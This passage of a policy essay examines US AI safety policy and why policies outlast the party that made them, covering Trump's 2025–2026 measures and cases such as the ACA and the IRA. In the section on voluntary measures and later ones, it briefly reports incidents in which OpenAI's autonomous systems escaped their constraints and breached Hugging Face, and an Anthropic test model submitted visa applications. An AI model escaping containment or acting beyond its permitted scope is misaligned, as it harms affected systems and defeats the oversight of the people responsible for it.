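Even if Harris had won, she would have needed Congress to increase the institute's funding and probably to ban voice impersonations. Researchers do score losing parties' promises, so someone could check whether the institute's budget grew or Congress passed a ban. But the results would mostly reflect the choices of the Republicans who controlled the government after the election, and would not show whether Democrats had meant what they wrote.

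This pair shows how vulnerable a safety rule is when it rests on an executive order that the other party has promised to repeal. Companies had known since December 2023, when Trump promised the repeal, that the reporting duty might last only until the next inauguration. The pair does not show that Republicans are better at keeping promises on AI, or that a platform makes a president act. Trump made his promise seven months before his party did, and would very likely have revoked the order even if the platform had not mentioned AI.

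### Did the order turn AI into a partisan issue?

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for the Republican promise. In a statement reproduced in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that by taking so much authority for himself, Biden "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". In a second statement, in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the Republican text an "unsurprising backlash" and objected to making AI laws "by executive decree".

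One defense of Biden's order is that Congress had passed no comparable law. Defense One reported in July 2024, more than eight months after Biden signed the order, that Congress had yet to take any substantial action on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act had become law in January 2021, but it mainly coordinated federal research and did not require developers to report safety tests. If Biden had waited for Congress, the government might have received no such reports.

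Kaushik said in the Defense One article that the order had bipartisan support and that many people would agree with its details. Ipsos polling from the autumn of 2023 found that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of its initiatives, including standards and tests to make sure AI systems are safe. Some other parts were less popular with Republicans. For example, only 39% supported making it easier for highly skilled immigrants to come to the United States. Biden might have given his opponents less to attack if he had put the safety tests in a separate order.

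Thierer is probably right that the order gave Republicans a target. Trump attacked it within five weeks, and the party's platform promised to repeal it. But in his statements, Thierer doesn't name a bill that had been likely to pass before Biden signed the order in October 2023 and failed because of it. Trump might also have campaigned against a bipartisan AI law if Biden had signed one, although he could not have repealed it without Congress. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how many Republicans sponsored AI safety bills before and after the order, and by asking those who withdrew their support why.

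## What has the second Trump administration done about AI safety?

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and imposed no comparable duty on AI companies. As of December 2026, his administration had not required developers of frontier models to test them or share the results. However, it kept the government's testing office and expanded its work, and in September 2026 Trump obtained written promises from six companies to use internal controls and outside audits. Companies can withdraw from nearly all of these arrangements at any time.

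### Common ground from the first term

In February 2019, Trump signed his first major order on AI, Executive Order 13859, which was mainly about research. He told federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, give researchers more access to government data and computing power, and train workers. He also told NIST to plan for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The order didn't require companies to do anything, but it made trustworthy AI a Republican president's stated aim more than four years before Biden signed his own AI order.

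Congress wrote much of the research effort into law through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The act passed as part of the annual defence authorisation, which Trump vetoed over unrelated provisions before Congress overrode him, according to a hearing charter from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). The Republican-controlled committee also noted that many of the 89 recommendations in a later bipartisan House report, including the advice to improve AI evaluations, matched Trump's second-term plans. Government research into whether AI systems are safe has therefore had support in both parties for years, though the parties disagree much more about compelling companies to act.

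### The Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. Much of it concerns data centers, exports and removing regulation, but one section covers testing frontier models and gives the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI is supposed to work with developers to find out whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praises this section for recognising that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

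The plan also backs research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called this a serious national security risk. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run a programme on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and making them harder to trick. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed this but wanted the programme to cover problems that industry neglects, such as interactions between multiple AI systems.

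The biosecurity section is stricter. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, so that nobody could easily order the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The White House wanted a way to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary statements. This is the closest the plan comes to a compulsory safety rule, but it applies to laboratories and their suppliers and would place no new duty on an AI company, even if its model explained how to design the virus.

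AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies the whole *2025 AI Action Plan* as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The plan is a list of recommended actions, so an agency that ignored one would answer only to the White House. Bullock thought the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed. The Federation of American Scientists called the plan's biosecurity and cybersecurity recommendations prudent, and offered its earlier proposals for reporting AI incidents as a way to help carry it out.

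### A framework for Congress

In March 2026 the administration published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), it consists of recommendations to guide Congress towards a unified federal approach to AI regulation. It followed a December 2025 order in which Trump tried to counter state AI laws.

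Congress can ignore the framework, and companies have nothing to comply with unless Congress makes it law. It does commit the administration to the view that Congress should legislate on AI, which is more than the Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform. But a "unified approach" could mean either national safety rules or removing state rules and adding little in their place.

### Testing models before release

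The government began testing unreleased models under Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI when more developers joined in May 2026. Every major American frontier developer was then taking part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes provided versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals. Cybersecurity Dive described the new agreements as the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of security threats from powerful AI.

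Developers had volunteered, although SecureWorld's headline described them as "subject to" the arrangement. SecureWorld also cited a New York Times report that the administration was considering a mandatory review before release, which Trump would have imposed by executive order. By this time, the treasury and commerce secretaries were among those weighing in on the White House's response to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

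Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his adviser in charge of AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

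Mitchell's headline makes the effect of the phone calls seem clearer than it is. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) found two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order gave it up to 30; some industry officials had wanted 14. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom others must consult. If the two texts were otherwise so similar, the administration had probably dropped the mandatory review before May 21, and the calls probably shortened the voluntary one.

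Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. These partners get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives August 1 as the deadline for officials to work out the details.

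Mitchell reported that the order contains no licensing or approval requirement. A developer can therefore skip the review, or release a model even after the review finds it dangerous. Transformer pointed out that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so a later administration could end the testing without asking Congress.

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants mandatory vetting instead. Under its proposal, CAISI or a new kind of private auditor would decide whether a model had adequate safeguards before the public could use it. Voluntary testing works well when a developer wants to know about its model's dangers, but mandatory vetting would also cover developers with something to hide, whose models officials would most want to examine.

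### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length.

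Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities (in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry) and for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A separate internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

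This structure is sensible, and a company that took it seriously would probably catch failures it now misses. But each company arranges its own audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet among themselves to agree on standards. An auditor has reasons to be lenient when it depends on the company for future work and applies standards the company helped write.

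Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies face no penalty for breaking their promises, though the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers and could conceivably treat a false public claim about safety audits as deception. A company could avoid this indirect enforcement by openly withdrawing from the accord.

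The signatories agreed that Congress or regulators might one day have good reason to "codify these steps" as the technology changes. Trump signed this while opposing tighter regulation, and a member of Congress who wanted to make the audits compulsory could quote it to him.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump talked about a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials with four leaders. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs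 the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It then had 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Its leaders also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

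Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force had already dealt with its first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

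The Super Intelligence Force has no new legal power to back up the warning. Bloomberg reported, citing a White House account, that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. Under its charter, the Force is to recommend improvements that agencies can make with their existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The administration does have informal leverage, since AI companies want federal contracts and the president's goodwill. That could make a developer report an incident promptly, but it also leaves much to the discretion of officials, who might be harder on a company that had annoyed the president.

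### Why the administration prefers voluntary measures

Trump's main argument is about China. He has said that slowing down could give Chinese companies an advantage, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). When the White House (2025) released the Action Plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that winning the AI race was "non-negotiable". Clayton bases his version of the argument on safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because the United States would be better able to deal with AI's dangers if it were ahead.

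The argument is strongest against rules that would stop American companies from training new models for a long time while Chinese companies continued, and weaker against audits and incident reports. Six leading American developers and suppliers have said they will hire auditors anyway, and none seems to expect to lose the race because of it. If voluntary audits are affordable, compulsory ones should not cost much more. A defender of Trump's approach could reply that legal duties bring lawsuits and paperwork, and that regulators may keep demanding a particular test long after researchers have found a better one. Those problems are real, but how serious they are depends on how Congress writes the law.

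The administration also argues that regulation burdens smaller companies. In his December 2025 order, Trump said that fifty different state regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This is a reasonable objection to rules that cover every business using AI, but rules for frontier models can exempt nearly all start-ups because few companies can afford to train one. Biden's reporting duty applied only above a very high computing threshold, and Trump's own order covers only the models that the NSA director selects. The cost of an audit would still burden a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI more than it would burden Google.

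AFP reported another argument, that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse the technology. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses a model to attack a hospital, and the threat of prison may deter hackers. But that threat doesn't make a developer's containment work. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions from any outside criminal.

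### Did Trump dismantle AI safety policy?

The claim that Trump rolled back AI safety policy rests mainly on the end of the reporting requirement for AI developers. His administration has since produced a good deal of policy on AI safety, but almost none of it is binding on developers.

| Policy | Who has to act | What they are to do | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (February 2019) | Federal agencies | Fund AI research and plan technical standards | The White House, within government |
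| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Mainly federal agencies | Evaluate frontier models, fund interpretability research, tighten DNA screening | The White House, within government; funders could enforce DNA screening |
| National framework (March 2026) | Congress | Consider a unified federal law | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Agencies, and developers who volunteer | Review models for up to 30 days | Not against developers |
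| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Run internal controls, hire an outside auditor, report to a board committee | No direct penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Federal officials | Report on risks and set up incident reporting | Only through existing powers |

Trump has been open about wanting fewer rules. In the June order published by the White House, he praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. A developer that had to report its safety tests under Biden's order could keep the results to itself in 2026. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the company's board, not to the government.

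The second Trump administration removed the compulsory part of federal AI safety policy but kept the voluntary part, which then grew. The testing office survived, and its agreements now cover every major American developer. In that respect, officials may know more about unreleased models than they did under Biden. The Action Plan also gave them a mandate to look for the dangers Biden had worried about, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

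The AI incidents of mid-2026 can't explain all of the growth in the administration's work on AI safety. CAISI signed the new testing agreements in May and Trump signed his order on June 2, before the breach of Hugging Face in July. The accord and the Force came after the breach, and their content fits the incidents closely. The companies promised to stop their models from hacking other systems, as OpenAI's had just done, and the Force's leaders demanded prompt notification. Earlier policy had concentrated on what people might do with a powerful model, while the accord and the Force also deal with what a model might do by itself.

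The incidents probably mattered, but Trump had other reasons to act in September. Researchers were issuing stronger warnings, voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down, and the midterms were five weeks away. If he only wanted a good headline before the election, he could have lost interest once it was over.

### Since the midterms

On December 3, 2026, a month after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the AI accord and set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they will put the internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review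 compliance by then.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor, but the accord still isn't law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding", and the White House announced no consequence for missing a deadline.

Trump's position has hardly changed. On November 6, RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quoted a post in which he urged states to embrace the technology and said that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brings. The Justice Department had announced a task force the day before. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will protect American AI from foreign states, organised criminals and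 fraudsters. The task force targets people who would steal or abuse the technology and gives developers no new safety duties.

The biggest personnel change came before the election, when Clayton took over the role of AI czar from Sacks, a technology investor. Sacks had stepped down by June, though AFP reported in October that he still advised Trump, as did Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Clayton was still in charge of the Force when the Justice Department announced its unit in November. His report is due about six weeks after the new Congress meets. By then, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call him to testify about it.

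## What makes a policy outlast the party that made it?

A policy is more likely to be undone when its opponents take power, but many policies survive, including some that passed without a single vote from the other party. Survival depends partly on how broad the original vote was, how hard the policy is to undo legally, and whether anyone would lose money or protection without it. Biden's AI executive order was vulnerable because Trump could revoke it alone and hardly anyone outside government had come to rely on the safety reports it required developers to file.

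### How often policies die

Government programmes can end, though many people in Washington believe they never do. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik explained that these people think of survivors such as Social Security and forget the programmes that didn't last.

Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated. Political turnover was one of the main causes, because an agency is more likely to be terminated when its opponents gain power. Lewis gives the example of the 1994 Contract with America, in which Republicans targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. Once they had a majority, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines. The National Biological Service became part of the third target, the Geological Survey, which still exists.

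Programmes inside agencies are vulnerable too. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress often restructured or ended programmes, and was most likely to do so when its partisan makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created them. Patashnik, citing this work, put the risk at four or five percent a year during a programme's first decade. If the risk stayed constant, between a third and two fifths of new programmes would be gone or substantially changed after ten years.

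These counts depend on how a researcher defines termination. The AI Safety Institute got a new name and mission under Trump but kept testing models, so one researcher might count it as terminated and another as surviving. A researcher could also mistakenly count an agency as surviving when it has kept its name but lost the staff who did the work.

Executive orders are easier to end, though most are never revoked. In the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower reports that later orders revoked 31% of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%. Many of the orders that survived are routine, so the average probably understates the risk to an order that a rival has campaigned against. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. On his first day back in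 office in 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's actions, including some that weren't executive orders. The older figures may therefore understate how much a new president will revoke now.

Thrower also found that presidents were less likely to change earlier orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress, or high public disapproval. Trump had a friendly Congress when he revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. In an earlier analysis of revocations from 1937 to 2013, *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Thrower argued that orders signed under unified government are more likely to be revoked, because a president with a friendly Congress has less reason to be moderate. Biden signed his AI order while Republicans controlled the House, so its revocation doesn't fit this pattern, but these studies describe averages and individual orders can differ.

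### What it takes to repeal a law

Researchers have also asked when parties manage to repeal a statute. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead describe using old newspapers and reference books to compile major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They then estimated how long laws last before Congress repeals them, using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment.

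Repeals were most likely when a majority party was ideologically united and had spent a long time in the minority. The two conditions reinforced each other. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995 after many years as the weaker party in Congress, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity raised the probability of repeal by an estimated 208%, roughly tripling it. For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

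A party's platform can announce a repeal long before the party can deliver one. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, examined three big repeal campaigns, all of which appeared in party platforms:

- Democrats called for an end to Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, in 1932. It was gone by the end of 1933.
- Between 1948 and 1980, Democrats called nine times for the repeal of all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act, which restricts labour unions. Its most contested clause, which lets states ban contracts that make union membership or fees a condition of employment, is still law.
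- Republicans called for repeal of the Affordable Care Act in 2012 and 2016 and failed to achieve it in 2017.

The parties have put several dozen other calls for repeal in their platforms since 1900, most of them now forgotten. These three campaigns were chosen because they were unusually prominent, so one success in three isn't an estimate of how often such planks work. But the nine planks against Taft–Hartley show how little a platform can do to a statute with enough defenders in Congress.

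### Do votes from both parties protect a law?

Research does not clearly show that a law lasts longer when both parties vote for it. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined when Congress amended significant laws. It found that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified coalitions, which were better able to entrench their policies.

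According to the pair's later project report on Grantome, a research-grants site, laws lasted longer if they passed under unified government and if the House and Senate were ideologically similar, but also if they were less divisive and less complex. Divided governments often produce bargains that neither side likes, which gives both sides reasons to reopen them. But a party with full control of government can still pass a law that hardly anyone opposes. The findings suggest that the law most likely to last would come from a unified government and provoke little conflict, so they don't support forcing laws through over the other party's objections.

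Maltzman and Shipan also count a law as changed whether Congress strengthened or weakened it. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, because a law on frontier models that never changed would soon require outdated tests. An amendment that updated the tests would help the policy, even though it would end the original bargain.

Parties can seldom pass major laws alone. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee tracked what congressional majorities set out to do and whether they succeeded. According to Maryland Today, which reported an early version of the work, 10 of the majorities' 254 priorities over thirty years were clear successes achieved without support from minority-party members and their top leaders. That is 4% of all their priorities, including those that failed, so the percentage among successes alone is higher.

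In their 2020 book *The Limits of Party*, Curry and Lee extended the count to 265 goals from 1985 to 2018. They wrote for the Niskanen Center that 90% of landmark laws since 2010 had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that majorities of both parties supported more than 80% of all laws enacted since 2012. The figure for landmark laws is more useful here, because Congress also passes many minor laws that nobody objects to.

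These numbers cover how laws pass, not how long they last. If most of both parties supported a law, probably neither was eager to repeal it anyway, so its survival can't simply be credited to the vote.

Prohibition is the clearest example of a policy that passed with broad support and still didn't last. Congress approved it easily in 1917, party seems to have played no role, and the states ratified it in only thirteen months. As a constitutional amendment, it was much harder to repeal than an ordinary statute. But its supporters had dismissed questions about enforcement. Mayhew and Yan cite a historian's finding that in 1926 state legislatures spent eight times as much on enforcing fish and game laws as on enforcing Prohibition. Politicians in several large cities ran against it, and juries there refused to convict. Prohibition was repealed after the Depression made the lost jobs and tax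 revenue harder to defend.

### Who would lose by repeal?

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* better explains why some reforms last. It looks at areas including taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading, and argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and put a new one in its place. People and companies then adapt to the reform, which makes it harder to reverse, a process political scientists call policy feedback.

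Airline deregulation became hard to reverse. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes, and the agency that had set them closed at the start of 1985. By then new airlines had entered the market and old ones had reorganised their routes, so going back would have meant rebuilding an agency and disrupting an industry. The tax reform of 1986 also had votes from both parties, but later Congresses added new tax breaks. The reform had closed tax breaks in return for lower rates, which gave each industry that lost one a strong reason to ask for it back. The public benefited from a simpler tax code but did not organise to defend it.

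Private investment can protect a rule in the same way. Maltzman and Shipan point out that people hold back from spending on compliance if they expect a law to be repealed or revised. This can make the expectation come true, because companies that haven't invested in compliance lose nothing from repeal and have no reason to resist it. Companies that expect a rule to last hire staff and build systems, and may later object to repeal if it would let competitors avoid the same expense.

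Some actions are also physically hard to reverse. In 2015 Obama ordered the recall of certain military equipment from police departments, including armoured vehicles that ran on tracks. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the military had destroyed much of the returned equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard had used old vehicles for target practice. An AI policy can also have lasting effects. A president can end a testing programme, but cannot make officials forget what they learned from it or withdraw a testing method that others have copied.

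Agencies help a policy last by keeping it working between elections. An agency with experienced staff and a reliable budget can write rules, collect evidence and warn Congress about what repeal would do. Without those resources, it leaves the law poorly enforced, as Prohibition was by 1926.

### Climate, health care and cryptocurrency

Four recent policies differ in how they came about and how much help they had from the other party.

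| Policy | How the United States adopted it | Support from the other party | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Obama's decision, 2016 | Congress did not vote on joining | Trump has withdrawn twice |
| Affordable Care Act | Statute, 2010 | No Republican votes on final passage | In force, after several cuts |
| Inflation Reduction Act | Budget reconciliation, 2022 | No Republican votes | Republicans have repealed much of the climate part |
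| GENIUS Act | Statute, 2025 | 18 Democratic senators and 102 Democratic representatives | Law, with its main rules due to take effect by January 2027 |

#### The Paris Agreement and the Inflation Reduction Act

The Paris Agreement, under which countries set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, is the best evidence for the view that a policy backed by only one party won't last. Obama brought the United States in without asking the Senate to ratify it as a treaty. Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave, and it did so in November 2020. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. US membership has changed each time the White House changed parties. Restrictions on foreign aid to groups that provide abortions have followed the same pattern since the 1980s.

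The Paris Agreement set no legally enforceable emissions target for the United States, so few American companies had to invest anything because of it. Its main beneficiaries were people around the world who would otherwise suffer from a warmer climate, many of whom could not vote in American elections or were not yet born. Partisanship made Trump want to leave, but the agreement's legal form made leaving easy, and he faced little organised pressure to stay.

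Democrats tried a more durable approach in the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered tax credits to companies that built clean power plants and factories, and to households that bought electric cars or solar panels. Much of the private investment went to Republican-held districts. This was close to Patashnik's recipe, and for a time it seemed to work. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans wrote to their Speaker asking him not to repeal energy credits that companies had relied on when they invested.

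In July 2025 Republicans cut the credits anyway, in a budget law that only two House Republicans opposed. The credit for new electric cars ended that September and the one for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. But nuclear power, geothermal energy and large batteries kept their credits into the 2030s, and the credit for capturing carbon dioxide survived too.

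The households were poor defenders of the act because anyone who had already claimed the car credit lost nothing when it ended, and most future buyers didn't know they would be buyers. Companies had more at stake and were better organised, but many of their representatives were willing to accept some losses in exchange for the tax cuts elsewhere in the law. Investment protected parts of the act, especially support for technologies that Republicans already liked, and gave wind and solar developers time to finish their projects.

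Democrats had also passed the act through reconciliation, which made its credits easier to cut because Republicans could use the same procedure. Tax measures are among the most exposed to repeal, according to Ragusa and Birkhead. The act is therefore decent evidence that party-line budget laws are vulnerable, but weaker evidence about a regulation that would need 60 votes both to pass and to repeal.

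#### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 helped people buy private health insurance, let states extend Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and stopped insurers from refusing customers who were already ill. It had an unpromising start. In surveys from 2010 and 2011 cited by Mayhew and Yan, majorities in 35 states viewed it unfavourably. Democrats had the 60 senators they needed partly because they had won a Minnesota seat by about 0.01% of the vote, after seven months of recounts.

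The Affordable Care Act's drafters were also badly prepared for resistance from the states. They expected states to cooperate, and no governor testified at the hearings. An official of the governors' association had warned that many states might not set up their own insurance marketplaces, but both parties ignored him. By 2018 only twelve jurisdictions ran one. States also sued, and in 2012 the Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional.

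House Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes to repeal the Affordable Care Act while Obama was president, according to the publisher of Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse*. In 2017 they had a president who would sign a repeal, but the last repeal bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, with three Republicans voting against it.

By then, millions of people had insurance through the law. Hospitals were receiving payments for patients who previously couldn't pay, and several Republican governors had expanded Medicaid and did not want to lose the federal money. People with cancer knew exactly what protection they might lose, so they had much more reason to call a senator than people who might one day buy an electric car.

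The Senate's rules helped too. Republicans used reconciliation for their repeal bills, which let them target the law's taxes and spending but made it hard to repeal its rules for insurers, because those were mostly regulation. Even so, one more Republican vote would have let the vice president break a tie in favour of repeal. People who explain the law's survival with great confidence would probably have explained its repeal just as confidently if that vote had gone the other way.

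Republicans still removed parts of the Affordable Care Act. In December 2017 they abolished the tax penalty for people without insurance. In 2025 they required many adults covered by the Medicaid expansion to work, study or volunteer, though they kept the expansion itself. The larger insurance subsidies that Democrats introduced in 2021 expired at the end of 2025 without a repeal, because Democrats had made them temporary.

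This case is strong evidence that a party-line law can survive, but it also shows that one-party sponsorship can cause problems. Supporters spent seven years defending the law from repeal. Mayhew and Yan write of such conflicts that "a congressional enactment can be just a first draft." Uncertainty over the law's future also made it harder for states and insurers to plan.

#### The GENIUS Act

Cryptocurrency shows that one party can put an issue in its platform without driving the other party away from it. In 2024 Republicans promised to end what they called the Democrats' "crypto crackdown", defend the right to mine Bitcoin and oppose a central bank digital currency. They did not promise the cryptocurrency law that Congress passed a year later.

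The GENIUS Act covers stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for every dollar's worth of tokens, publish a monthly report of what its reserves contain, and have an accounting firm examine the report. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in May 2025, partly over consumer protection and partly over the Trump family's own cryptocurrency business. After changes, the bill passed the Senate 68 to 30 in June and the House 308 to 122 in July.

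Several conditions made Democratic support possible. The bill dealt narrowly with stablecoins, so Democrats could vote for it without endorsing the whole Republican plank. Those who wanted tighter rules could get some of them. The industry wanted a law because clear rules would encourage banks and payment companies to use stablecoins, and it had money to spend on the campaigns of friendly politicians in both parties.

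It is too early to say whether the act will last, because it is less than eighteen months old and Trump, who signed it, is still president. We can learn something from it about how a partisan cause can win votes from the other side, but almost nothing yet about what happens after a change of power. If the research on investment is right, the act should become harder to repeal as companies build their businesses around its rules.

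It is also an awkward example for AI safety. Stablecoin companies accepted audits in return for a bigger market. Frontier AI developers can already sell their models in the United States, so they would gain less by accepting compulsory tests.

### Who would defend an AI safety rule?

A rule that makes developers test frontier models looks more like the simple tax code of 1986 than like health insurance. It makes almost everyone a little less likely to suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease, but nobody can tell afterwards whom it saved. If the rule works, there may be no disaster to remind voters why they wanted it. The costs fall on a few companies that can measure them and employ lobbyists.

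A policy can still last when its benefits are diffuse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 put large costs on car manufacturers and power companies to benefit the whole public. The Senate first passed it by 73 votes to none, and it is still law more than fifty years later, despite many attempts to weaken the rules made under it. It gave a federal agency real powers and let citizens sue polluters. It also pushed car manufacturers towards catalytic converters, whose makers then had an interest in strict standards. But people could see smog, whereas they cannot easily tell whether an AI developer has tested a model properly.

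AI safety rules could gain organised defenders in similar ways. Independent auditors would be one obvious group, because compulsory audits would guarantee them customers. They would defend the requirement, but perhaps not a strict version of it, because the companies they audit would choose and pay them. A law that only required developers to publish a policy would not create an industry to defend it.

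Developers may defend a rule once they have spent money complying with it. A company that properly sets up the audits and controls promised in the September 2026 accord has a reason to want competitors to do the same. But it could also prefer to keep the arrangement voluntary so that it can stop if the cost becomes inconvenient.

Banks, hospitals, power companies and others that run critical systems might be more dependable supporters. Under Trump's June 2026 order, some of them can get early access to models, which turns a vague public benefit into a service for organisations with money and political contacts in every state. If early access prevents expensive breaches, they would have a concrete reason to complain if a later president tried to end it. But the arrangement is new and voluntary.

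Officials are the other likely defenders, since those who use the results of the government's model tests will probably want to keep receiving them under either party. But officials cannot lobby for their own budget as freely as a company can, and Berry and colleagues found significant changes in programmes' funding as well as terminations.

The risk of one-party sponsorship depends on a policy's legal form. A statute that needs 60 votes in the Senate is at risk mainly before enactment, when the other party can block it. Once it passed, its opponents would normally need 60 votes to repeal it. The money for enforcement would be easier to attack, as the taxes and subsidies in the Affordable Care Act were. The 60-vote requirement would also disappear if a Senate majority abolished the filibuster.

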